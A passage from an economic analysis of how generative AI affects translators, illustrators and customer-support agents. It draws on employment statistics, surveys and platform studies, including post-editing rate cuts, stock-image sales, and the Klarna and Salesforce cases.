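The official figures for the 2010s are also hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reports that growth almost stopped around 2010, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports a rise of almost half between 2008 and 2018. The BLS changed its method after 2018, so its older and newer counts aren't directly comparable.

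### Post-editing

Machine translation has changed how translators work as well as how much work there is. In post-editing, an agency runs the text through a machine and pays a translator to correct the result. Translators used machine translation long before ChatGPT. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* reports that just over 70 percent of independent translators in Europe used it, half of them only occasionally. Two years later, Slator's market report named post-editing as the industry's dominant way of working, according to Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?*.

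Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to take less time. One translator told the Financial Times that agencies halved their rates per word when they introduced it. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Čermoch would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour.

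Translators probably can't speed up that much. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, or $50 an hour. The agency then switches to post-editing and pays 5 cents a word. If the translator can carefully correct 700 words an hour, hourly output rises by 40 percent but hourly pay falls to $35. Clients would have to order twice as many words to keep translators' total income the same, and translators would have to work 43 percent more hours.

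Some translators say post-editing doesn't save them any time. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, finds it two or three times harder than translating, because a careful check means reading the original and the machine's version side by side. The OECD reports similar complaints from language professionals, who think that clients overrate the machine's output and underestimate how long it takes to correct. They also doubt that anyone can become a good post-editor without first translating a great deal.

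The pay cuts fit either phase of the inflection-point model, but Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise explains them more directly. The machine takes over the part of the job that needs the most skill, finding the right words, and leaves the checking to the translator. The Financial Times describes experienced translators who refuse post-editing and leave, while less skilled people take their place. But the theory would also predict rising employment, which has not happened in the United States.

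Post-editing itself may not last. The Financial Times reports that more companies now publish machine translations without a human check. Rivas Ginel, Hackenbuchner and colleagues (2026), in *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry*, quote a project manager from a 2021 study who had already noticed clients accepting unedited output as long as it contained no outright mistranslation. In their own 2024 interviews with 29 people in the industry, they found that speed and the ability to handle large volumes had become basic expectations. Dropping post-editors is a clearer sign of replacement than cutting their rates, because it removes the paid work.

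### Jobs and pay up to 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* reports 78,300 US jobs in 2023 and 73,900 in 2025. It also gives the self-employed share, which fell from 32 percent to 28 percent, so self-employed workers and employees can be estimated separately.

| US translators and interpreters | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 78,300 | 73,900 | −6% |
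| Self-employed | about 25,100 | about 20,700 | −17% |
| Employees | about 53,200 | about 53,200 | 0% |

The whole decline comes from the self-employed. A separate survey of employers shows that staff numbers held up, with 51,560 employees in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and 52,060 in the May 2025 figures that WageDex republishes. These are survey estimates for a small occupation, but the split between staff and the self-employed is what one would expect if AI mainly replaces work that clients buy one text at a time. Consistent with this, new online translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to an index cited by the Financial Times.

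The Financial Times also finds that translators' share of all US employees is almost 20 percent below its peak. The number of employed translators has barely changed since 2023, so most of that fall probably came earlier, when the pandemic was disrupting work, especially for interpreters. The whole fall therefore can't be attributed to language models.

Staff translators' pay has held up better than the stories about post-editing suggest. The median employee earned $57,090 in 2023, $59,440 in 2024 and $60,170 in 2025, so the latest rise was 1.2 percent before inflation. The 2025 median is still well above the $50,980 median for all US occupations. The Financial Times reports translators' typical pay falling below the average for the whole economy, which can also be true because very high earners pull that average far above the median. Neither figure for translators includes the freelancers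 whose rates agencies have cut.

Official job forecasts have changed more than actual job numbers so far. The BLS predicted 18 percent growth for 2016 to 2026, to 80,300 jobs, as Slator reported at the time, and later 20 percent for 2021 to 2031. For 2025 to 2035 it predicts 2 percent. The decline may be more advanced in Europe. Volkova (2025), in *Europe's Language Services in Decline*, reports that the sector's revenue and employment are clearly falling, and blames AI tools along with stronger competition and changing client expectations.

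Translation companies in China delivered nearly 30 percent of tasks by machine alone and post-edited about 40 percent, according to the country's 2026 industry report. 樊 (2026), in the newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, takes these figures from a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads the graduate translation school at Beijing International Studies University. The industry's output value fell in 2025, but the number of practitioners grew by 0.9 percent a year, to about 6.87 million.

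Peng warned against too much pessimism, because the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. This is little comfort for translators, since the industry as a whole may be growing while they lose business if customers have moved their spending to those companies. The rise in practitioners isn't very reassuring either, because someone who translates two documents a month may be counted the same as a full-time translator. If more people share a smaller output, each would earn less.

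### Interpreters and specialists

Written translation is probably doing worse than the combined US figures for translators and interpreters suggest, because interpreting is partly protected by law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires US courts and schools to provide language services, and most states require court interpreters to be certified. These rules sustain demand for interpreters even if the software is good. The BLS also expects more work for sign language interpreters because deaf people are increasingly using video relay services, in which an interpreter joins the call.

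Interpreters have first lost work at ordinary business meetings. 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with four translators, quotes Anna, the owner of a small agency, who estimates that AI has cut interpreting orders by at least 20 percent. Small and medium-sized meetings now often use AI subtitles, which Anna considers good enough when a speaker just reads out slides. Clients still want a human interpreter for confidential or lively discussions, and Anna charges direct clients 8,000 yuan a day, up from 3,500 some years ago. Foreign companies were also withdrawing from China and the pandemic had stopped most conferences, so one owner's estimate isn't enough to isolate the effect of AI.

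Medical work has kept Anna's agency going, with steady orders from drug approvals, foreign inspections and medical conferences. Revenue has stayed at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year since 2023, not far below its pre-pandemic level. Ordinary written translation has fared much worse. Anna thinks AI can do 95 percent of it, and most clients will pay no more than 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, whereas good direct clients once paid 350 to 500.

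The translator who told the Financial Times about halved rates works on legal, financial and academic texts, so legal work may be less safe than medical work, even though mistakes in both can be expensive. How translators find their clients may matter as much as what they translate. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators early in 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*. The legal and literary translators mostly worked directly with clients and chose their own tools, while those in medicine, advertising and software design more often worked through agencies or companies that prescribed the tools. An agency can require post-editing from everybody it hires, but a law firm that has used the same translator for years may never ask for it. This is only a plausible explanation, because the sample was small and included just one translator in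 medicine and two in law.

The main evidence on literary translation is a survey that the Society of Authors, a British trade union, ran almost three years ago, in January 2024. It received 787 responses from members and other authors. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had already lost work because of generative AI. Publishers Weekly adds that 43 percent of literary translators and 37 percent of illustrators had earned less because of it. People who had lost work had more reason to answer, and only some of the 787 respondents were translators, so the true shares could be quite different. Eight percent of translators said a publisher or other client had asked them to use generative AI.

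Publishers still seem to want a human translator involved. Peng claims that no regular publisher would print an unedited machine translation, and the freelance study found a smaller effect on creative texts. Literary translators may therefore keep getting commissions for longer, but more of those commissions may be for post-editing.

The verdicts below use the categories from the sign-change test. For translation, "no visible effect" often means that data are missing, because nobody counts legal, medical or literary translation jobs separately.

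| Kind of work | Verdict | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine written translation | Substitution with no complement phase observed | A study showing that translation software raised demand before 2010 |
| Literary translation | Substitution with no complement phase observed, but only from survey answers | Publishers' records of how many translations they commission |
| Legal translation | No visible effect on the amount of work, though some rates have halved | Counts of jobs from law firms, courts and agencies |
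| Medical translation | No visible effect | Orders from more than one agency, with written work separate from interpreting |
| Interpreting | No visible effect, with early reports of losses at routine meetings | Official figures that count interpreters separately |

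## Illustration

Translators worked alongside poor machine translation for decades before it became good. Illustrators had almost no such period, because few clients could get a usable picture from a written description before DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to the public in 2022. If AI raised demand for illustrators, it probably did so in the first year or two after that.

### Why illustrators may never have gained

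Clients can judge whether an AI-generated picture is good enough by looking at it, which a publisher who reads no Czech can't do with a chatbot's Czech translation. Clients can therefore write the prompt themselves and keep the whole saving, instead of depending on an illustrator to pass it on through lower prices.

In the inflection-point model, demand for illustrators rises at first only if early AI cuts the cost of making a picture by more than it cuts the most clients will pay for one. The number of jobs is proportional to the gap between that top price and the cost. Suppose a picture costs an illustrator $200 in time, the most any client would pay is $400, and an image generator cuts the cost to $150. For a blog post, where a rough picture is good enough, the top price might drop to $200. The gap then shrinks from $200 to $50, and illustrators lose three quarters of this work. For a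 book cover, the client may want a particular artist's style and clear rights to the picture, so the top price might drop only to $380. With the same $50 saving, the gap then grows from $200 to $230, and illustrators gain 15 percent more work.

### Artists who use the tools and artists who don't

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) provides the best evidence that image generators help artists. It examined more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Boston University's summary of the study, *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), reports that artists' output doubled in the first month after they took up tools such as Midjourney, then settled about 25 percent above its old level. Ratings of their work rose by up to 50 percent over time. Their most original pictures became more original, but their average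 picture became less original.

A follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared artists who adopted generative AI with similar artists who had not. At first, a small group of adopters contributed more new ideas in total because they made many more pictures, although a smaller share of those pictures was new.

These gains in output and popularity don't show that anyone bought more illustration. Even if every extra picture sold, other artists could have lost those sales. Suppose 100 illustrators share 1,000 commissions a year, ten each. Twenty of them adopt AI and take on 12.5 each. If clients still order 1,000 pictures, the other 80 illustrators are left with 750, or about 9.4 each. Comparing the two groups would show adopters with a third more work, although the total number of commissions hadn't changed.

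Artists who don't use AI tools do seem to be worse off. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large platform for anime- and manga-style art. They followed the majority of established artists who did not make AI their main tool. After a prominent image generator came out, these illustrators uploaded significantly less. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often, which can hurt artists who depend on an audience for their income. Uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters from series with a large influx of AI pictures, such as Pokémon, so a general loss of interest in Pixiv is a less likely explanation.

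Comic artists on Pixiv reduced their uploads less. Kim and colleagues attribute this to comics needing a consistent style across panels. That protection weakens as image generators get better at drawing the same character repeatedly. However, uploads are only an indirect sign of paid work, since many people post pictures for free.

Many professionals have adopted AI without earning more from it. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a company that sells design assets. Of those surveyed, 58 percent used AI every day, but only one in four had seen any financial benefit. More than half didn't tell their clients they used it. These answers fit the adoption bind that Hasan described among Bangladeshi freelancers, where competition takes away the reward for working faster.

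The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* is more optimistic. Artists in the US data mostly use AI for early ideas, drafts and basic tasks, which suggests that AI is changing how artists work more than it is replacing them. But a survey of how artists use AI can't count the clients who used AI instead of contacting an artist.

### Stock images

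Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses and publishers license instead of commissioning their own. In December 2022 one of the largest stock platforms began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it kept its ban on AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used that difference as a natural experiment. They compared about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, before and after the change. Every image on the platform costs the same, so price competition can't explain the results.

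Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same research.

| Change caused by admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists, all kinds | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists making images without AI | −23% | −29% |
| Sales, all images | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | Substantial fall | −28% |

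Estimates for the whole market changed a great deal between versions, but the estimated loss to artists working without AI barely changed. According to the 2026 figures, for every 100 images the platform would have sold under the ban, it sold 182, of which 72 were made without AI and about 110 with it. Sales of images that needed a photographer or illustrator were therefore more than a quarter lower than they would have been under the ban. The web designers in the earlier example faced the same problem when some of their new customers could make a site without them.

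Sales of images made without AI fell by about as much as the number of artists making them, so average sales per artist stayed roughly the same. The artists who stayed may still have lost sales, because Goldberg and Lam found signs that the weaker artists left. If those artists had sold little to begin with, their leaving should have raised the average.

Whether illustrators gained depends partly on whether people who sell AI images count as illustrators. If they do, the occupation grew by nearly half. But many of the sellers were new to the platform, and prompting takes different skills from drawing, so that growth is little reassurance to established illustrators.

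The loss may also be somewhat exaggerated. Artists who wanted to avoid AI competition could switch to brand images, which would raise output in the comparison group and make the ordinary search terms look worse by comparison. Goldberg and Lam can't observe each sale, so they infer sales from whether an image had ever sold by a given date. Their figures also combine photographs with illustrations. Artists working without AI had smaller losses in pictures of people, perhaps because sellers need a legal release from anyone recognisable, which is harder to get for an AI likeness.

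Goldberg and Lam think few of the platform's clients gave up stock images altogether and made their own, because these customers pay largely for reliable sourcing and copyright. A small business that needs a picture for a flyer may care less about either.

### Logos and commissioned art

*Threatened by AI* (Lysyakov and Viswanathan, 2023) studies how designers reacted when a platform for design contests introduced an AI system for simple logos. In these contests, several designers submit entries and the client pays for the best. The system is the closest example in illustration and design of an early, weak version of the technology. But it competed with the designers from the start, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence of a phase in which AI helps workers before replacing them.

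The designers reacted in different ways. Lysyakov and Viswanathan draw on a theory that people respond to a threat according to their abilities. A designer who can handle complicated briefs has alternatives that a maker of simple logos lacks. The study's sample includes only designers who were active both before and after the system arrived, so it leaves out anyone who quit immediately. It can show how designers adapted, but not how much work they lost as a group.

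The main evidence of a complement phase in commissioned art comes from China. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied the country's leading platform for outsourced art after an advanced image generator unexpectedly leaked. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose. The inflection-point model predicts lower prices and more orders when AI complements an occupation.

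As with stock images, though, a platform's total doesn't show who got the extra orders. Established illustrators may have worked faster and attracted new customers, or newcomers may have used the leaked software to undercut them. Image work on the Western freelance platforms discussed earlier either declined or showed no significant change after the first generators came out. The Chinese result therefore suggests that illustrators may have gained at some point, but it is too isolated to establish that they did.

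### The Association of Illustrators survey

The Association of Illustrators (AOI), a British trade body, asked illustrators in 2026 how AI had affected their work, and 549 replied. The Beijing News' *AI冲击插画行业* (2026) describes the results in detail.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had lost work because a client used generative AI | 46% (32% in 2025) |
| Earned less from illustration over the past 12 months | More than half |
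| Earned less than half as much as before | 22% |
| Had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Had faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Had been given shorter deadlines | 27% |

Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate its value, more than half put their loss at £2,500 or more over the year, and nearly a quarter put it at £10,000 or more.

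Respondents to the Association of Illustrators' (AOI) *AI and the Future of Illustration* questionnaire chose to take part. The AOI opened it to illustrators across the UK, asked them to pass it on to colleagues and agents, and told them it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. Illustrators who have lost work have more reason to respond, although the AOI also asked for replies from people whom AI had not affected. The AOI also has a position to defend, as one of the bodies behind a report that, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, warned that generative AI was already depriving creators of their livelihoods.

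The share reporting lost work could have risen from 32 to 46 percent even if losses were slowing down, because someone who lost a commission in 2024 can truthfully say so in every later survey. The two surveys may also have reached different people. In the Society of Authors' survey of January 2024, which had a different sample from both, a quarter of illustrators had already reported losing work.

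Even with a perfect sample, the share of illustrators who lost work would not show how total demand changed. Suppose 100 illustrators have ten commissions each and 46 of them lose one to AI. The total falls by 4.6 percent. If the other 54 each gained one, the total would rise by 0.8 percent, but 46 percent would still have lost work. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), British photographers who answered a trade body's survey reported a 10 percent rise in income despite the lost work, although commissions were trending downwards.

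The income figures also need a comparison. Freelancers' earnings vary from year to year, so some would have earned less even without AI, and the AOI cautions in its report that a weak economy and long-squeezed creative budgets also played a part. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of illustration 2025* (2025), which covers an international survey, reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK. But more illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. If those who lost the most work stopped being full-time, the median for the rest could rise without anyone earning more.

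The answers about clients' briefs are harder to attribute to the economy. An AI mood board might help the illustrator see what the client has in mind. Redrawing an AI picture is closer to post-editing in translation, because the client has already made the main creative decisions and may expect to pay less. Comic artists reported both lost jobs and requests to redraw or refine AI art (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). The survey doesn't show whether these requests replaced full commissions or came from clients who would otherwise have hired nobody.

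### US creative industries

Employment figures don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they cover much more than illustration. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there is no general recession now.

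Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the decline, and written publishing for more than 70,000 of the lost jobs. Neither loss is strong evidence about illustrators, because newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for decades, and film studios have merged and moved production abroad while audiences turned to creators on social media. Hollywood's losses also began when AI could make pictures but not usable films. Graphic design is closer to illustration, and employment there had been stable for years before its recent fall.

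Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the creative industries is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. This contrast is consistent with AI's influence, but also with some of the other explanations. Social media creators compete with television and magazines far more than with concerts, and a company can send animation work abroad but not a local theatre performance. The figures also count everyone who works in an industry, including accountants, and probably miss most freelance illustrators.

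### Verdict by kind of work

The evidence favours replacement, with no sign of an earlier phase in which AI helped workers. It is strongest for stock images, where there is a comparison group and the first measured change was a fall in sales of human-made work. The conclusion is tentative for commissioned illustration because of the Chinese platform.

The effect on children's books is harder to judge. *Is AI destroying the art and magic of children's books?* (Foley, 2026) describes AI-made titles as being everywhere, but a person who publishes dozens of them might never have hired an illustrator. Those books reduce illustrators' work only if they take sales from human-illustrated books or lead established publishers to use AI illustrations too. There is even less evidence on game art. Qiao and colleagues' estimates for game development cover whole projects, so they could rise even if artists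 got less work.

| Kind of work | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images made without AI | Substitution with no complement phase observed | Sales down 28% on a large platform, photographs included |
| Commissioned illustration | Tentatively the same | Losses in some Western freelance data and UK surveys, against more orders on a Chinese platform |
| Comics | No visible effect on the amount of paid work | Smaller fall in uploads than for illustrators, some reports of lost jobs |
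| Children's books | No visible effect | Many AI-made titles, but no count of illustrators' commissions |
| Games | No visible effect | No separate figures for artists |

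## Customer support

Translators and illustrators mostly work for clients, who can try a chatbot instead. Support agents usually work for the company that sold the product or for an outsourcing firm. Their employer decides whether AI helps them with cases or handles cases without them, and may do both. Customers rarely pay for each question, so cheaper support creates more work for agents only if the company decides to offer more of it or gains customers.

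### An assistant for support agents

The best evidence that AI helps support workers comes from before ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses for a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The company gave 1,636 of them an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant was built on GPT, the family of language models later used in ChatGPT. It suggested replies during chats and linked to the company's technical documentation. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them.

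The company could train only a few people at a time, so agents on the same team got the assistant in different months. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents with and without it. The assistant raised the number of cases agents resolved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2 to about 2.3. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the result, but the gain was similar for 22 agents the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

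With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more cases an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not use it.

Beginners gained most because the assistant gave them the best agents' answers. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, and marked the ones that the company's top performers had handled. The model could learn, for example, which questions a good agent asks before diagnosing a login problem, and then suggest them to a beginner. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and these estimates are noisy.

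An assistant seems to save much less time on simple cases. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 new agents, who handled problems such as refunds and late deliveries. Access to an assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent, but that step took only about 36 seconds of a chat lasting almost eight minutes. This shortened the whole chat by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. The best agents' ratings fell and more of their customers came back, perhaps because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

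Neither experiment shows whether AI raised demand for agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or total hiring, and warned that a company could respond to more productive novices either by hiring more of them or by building AI to replace them. If the number of cases stays the same, a 15 percent productivity gain means a company needs 13 percent fewer agents. Agents were also less likely to quit once they had the assistant, which would leave fewer vacancies for newcomers.

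### From suggesting replies to resolving cases

The training that makes an AI assistant useful to support agents also prepares AI to work without them. A company used to depend on its best agents to know what to ask and how to calm an angry customer. A system trained on their recorded chats learns much of this, and the company can keep using it after those agents leave. Once the system's suggestions for a certain kind of question are nearly always right, the company has little reason to pay someone to read them and click "send".

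The 2020 assistant was far from able to replace agents. They followed about 38 percent of its suggestions, and it typically made none in 30 to 40 percent of chats. But half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access. The assistant cut the time for these by about 10 percent, less than the 14 percent for moderately rare problems, because agents already knew the common answers. Yet common questions are the most attractive to automate fully, because the AI has the most examples to learn from and can take over the most work. A small productivity gain on routine questions therefore doesn't mean that the people who answer them are safe from replacement.

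Besides writing a good reply, an AI that resolves cases by itself has to verify the customer, look up the order in the company's systems, apply the company's rules and then act, for instance by issuing a refund. It also has to recognise when to pass the case to a person. When the AI only assists a human worker, the worker handles these extra steps and can catch the AI's mistakes. The industry calls a system that resolves cases by itself an "AI agent", which is confusing because human support workers are also called agents.

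The cosmetics company L'Oréal uses both kinds of system, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes. Now the adviser types a request and gets the code in about a minute. Across 25 North American brands, the average case takes about 2.5 minutes instead of seven. With this tool alone, advisers would need 2.8 times as many cases to stay as busy as before. On two of the brands' websites, a separate system verifies shoppers, finds their parcels and answers their questions without a human, using only pre-approved wording. L'Oréal wants it to handle 60 percent of questions about order status.

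At Alibaba, customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it fails. A Philippine worker quoted by Hiru News said of a similar arrangement that agents don't receive the issues AI resolves, "leaving us with no tasks to work on".

### How many agents a company still needs

Once AI resolves cases by itself, the number of agents a company needs depends on the number of contacts, the share that AI resolves, and the time each remaining case takes.

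Suppose a company gets 60,000 contacts a month. Half are simple and take an agent 5 minutes, and half are hard and take 15. That makes 10,000 hours of work, and each agent can spend 100 hours a month with customers, so the company needs 100 agents. If AI then resolves 80 percent of the simple contacts, it handles 40 percent of all contacts but saves only 20 percent of the work. The average remaining contact takes 13.3 minutes instead of 10, because most of those left are hard.

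| Situation | Contacts | Share AI resolves | Minutes per remaining case | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60,000 | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| Assistant that raises cases per hour by 15% | 60,000 | 0% | 8.7 | 87 |
| AI resolves 80% of simple cases | 60,000 | 40% | 13.3 | 80 |
| The same AI, 25% more contacts of both kinds | 75,000 | 40% | 13.3 | 100 |
| AI also resolves a third of hard cases | 60,000 | 57% | 12.7 | 55 |

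AI can therefore handle 40 percent of contacts without any job losses if contacts grow by a quarter. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2025), 55 percent of support managers reported stable staffing and higher customer volumes. But the growth needed to protect jobs rises quickly as AI improves. In the last row, AI handles 57 percent of contacts instead of 40, and contacts would have to grow by 82 percent to keep all 100 agents employed.

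The number of agents needed also depends on which kinds of contacts increase. Customers may ask a chatbot questions at midnight that they wouldn't have bothered to ask by phone. If the 15,000 extra contacts in the fourth row were all simple, AI would resolve 12,000 of them, and the company would need about 83 agents instead of 100.

Some customers may take their questions to outside AI tools instead of contacting the company. *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. When someone asks ChatGPT how to reset a router, the company has no record of the question, so it may see fewer contacts without knowing why.

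A case that AI has "resolved" may also come back. At Alibaba, 38 percent of chats with human agents led to another contact about the same issue within three days. If a quarter of the 24,000 contacts that AI resolves in the third row returned to a human as five-minute cases, the company would need 85 agents instead of 80. It might need more if customers came back angry. In *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, Davison (2026) reports that 87 percent of customers considered it essential to have a person available when a company uses generative AI.

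### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of AI replacing support workers. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of all its chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In mid-2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said people would serve VIP customers while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna also began recruiting its own customers as support workers who would log in when needed. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna among companies that went back to hiring people after AI fell short.

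Klarna kept automating after it returned to human agents. In November 2025 it estimated that its AI did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). These figures come from a company that wants to impress investors, and they only measure how much work the AI did. Klarna could have dismissed fewer than 853 agents, especially since its business was growing.

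The savings figure is also hard to interpret. Divided by 853 agents, it comes to about $70,000 each. That is roughly twice the annual pay of an American call-centre worker, and Filipino workers earn far less. The figure may cover more than one year or include costs besides pay.

Klarna's rehiring does not necessarily contradict the inflection-point model. In that model, AI can harm workers first and help them later only if it gets worse, but the model assumes that everyone knows what AI can do. A company that overestimates AI may cut too many jobs and then hire some people back to correct its mistake. The new jobs may also be worse than the old ones, since on-demand work gives agents less certain hours than a permanent job.

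Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the software company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, explaining, "I need less heads." Rogelberg repeats the figure in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, but the figure doesn't show how service changed or how many people left the company, since some may have moved to other jobs there. Salesforce also sells AI systems for customer service, so announcing a large cut of its own also advertises its products. Benioff's statement is good evidence that management wanted fewer agents, but weaker evidence that AI could do all their work.

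### What managers report

Gartner, which sells research and advice to managers, including those who run support departments, surveyed 275 support leaders in July and August 2026. The survey covers many more companies than the famous cases do. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21 percent had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If all the companies were the same size and the others had cut nobody because of AI, the total loss would be about 3.5 percent of agents. Companies differ in size, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

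Layoff figures leave out the jobs that disappear when companies don't replace people who leave. Twenty percent of leaders said forced reductions were part of their strategy, but 45 percent reported a hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, so a company that stopped hiring completely could lose around half its agents in a year without dismissing anyone. In Gartner's previous survey, of 321 leaders in the autumn of 2025, 20 percent had reduced staffing because of AI, but 63 percent were gradually reducing frontline headcount by not replacing everyone who left (Gartner, 2026). Perhaps many had only just started, or managers don't count an unfilled vacancy as a cut caused by AI.

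The share reporting AI-related cuts rose only from 20 to 21 percent between the two surveys, even though AI improved a great deal. The surveys may have reached different companies, so this isn't strong evidence that the cuts have stopped. Costs may be one reason companies are cautious. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4 percent of organisations in the 2026 survey had achieved the financial return they expected from AI.

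Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. By the summer, 7 percent of the leaders surveyed had rehired after earlier reductions and 11 percent planned to. If the 7 percent all belong to the 21 percent that cut because of AI, a third of those companies have already rehired. But a company that cuts 100 agents and rehires five counts the same as one that rehires all 100. Gartner also says the economy influenced most of the recent cuts more than automation alone did. Its clients pay for help with these decisions, so it has some interest in describing them as complicated.

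### Global headcounts and offshore growth

The clearest sign of falling employment comes from Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The company, which sells workforce data, puts global call-centre headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, which came about a year after ChatGPT's release. At the end of each of the last eight quarters, headcount was lower than a year earlier, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since 2009. The latest drop was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries.

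Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two had moved together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general economic slump is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both. The comparison may understate AI's effect, since AI can also do some of the other office work. But call centres had hired heavily while people shopped online during the pandemic, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from a later correction to that hiring or from the effect of older kinds of self-service, such as parcel-tracking pages.

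The Philippines seems to contradict this decline. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts the country's continued growth with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that customer support would be "totally gone". Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, points out that call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. He attributes this to AI making each call cheaper, so that companies serve more customers and open more channels. If he is right, the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

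The 2 million figure comes from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's trade body. It probably includes back-office and IT workers as well as people who answer customers, so call-centre jobs could shrink while the total rises. The growth also began long before the current AI tools, and Slok does not estimate what would have happened without them.

| Evidence | Result | Interest of the source |
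|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs' global headcount | Down 5.3% since December 2023 | Sells workforce data |
| Gartner's survey of 275 leaders | 21% cut agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average | Sells advice to these managers |
| Philippine industry count | Up every year from 2016 to 2025 | Trade body that promotes the industry |
| Slok's explanation of that growth | AI lowers costs and creates more work | Employed by an investment firm |

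Slok also cites national unemployment rates, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from about 7 to 6 percent in India. These rates are far too broad to show job losses in call centres. The Philippine labour force has roughly 50 million people, so if 5 percent of the industry's 2 million workers lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Both countries were also recovering from the pandemic in 2021, which would have lowered unemployment anyway.

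Evidence from the Philippine industry is mixed. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), about 8 percent of companies had cut headcount, probably because they had automated certain tasks. Nearshore Americas describes foreign outsourcing firms still expanding in the country, including a new Concentrix site expected to create 4,000 jobs, even though the trade body has lowered its employment forecast for 2028. Announced sites may not mean a net gain in jobs, since a company can open one site while shrinking another.

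### Separating AI from offshoring

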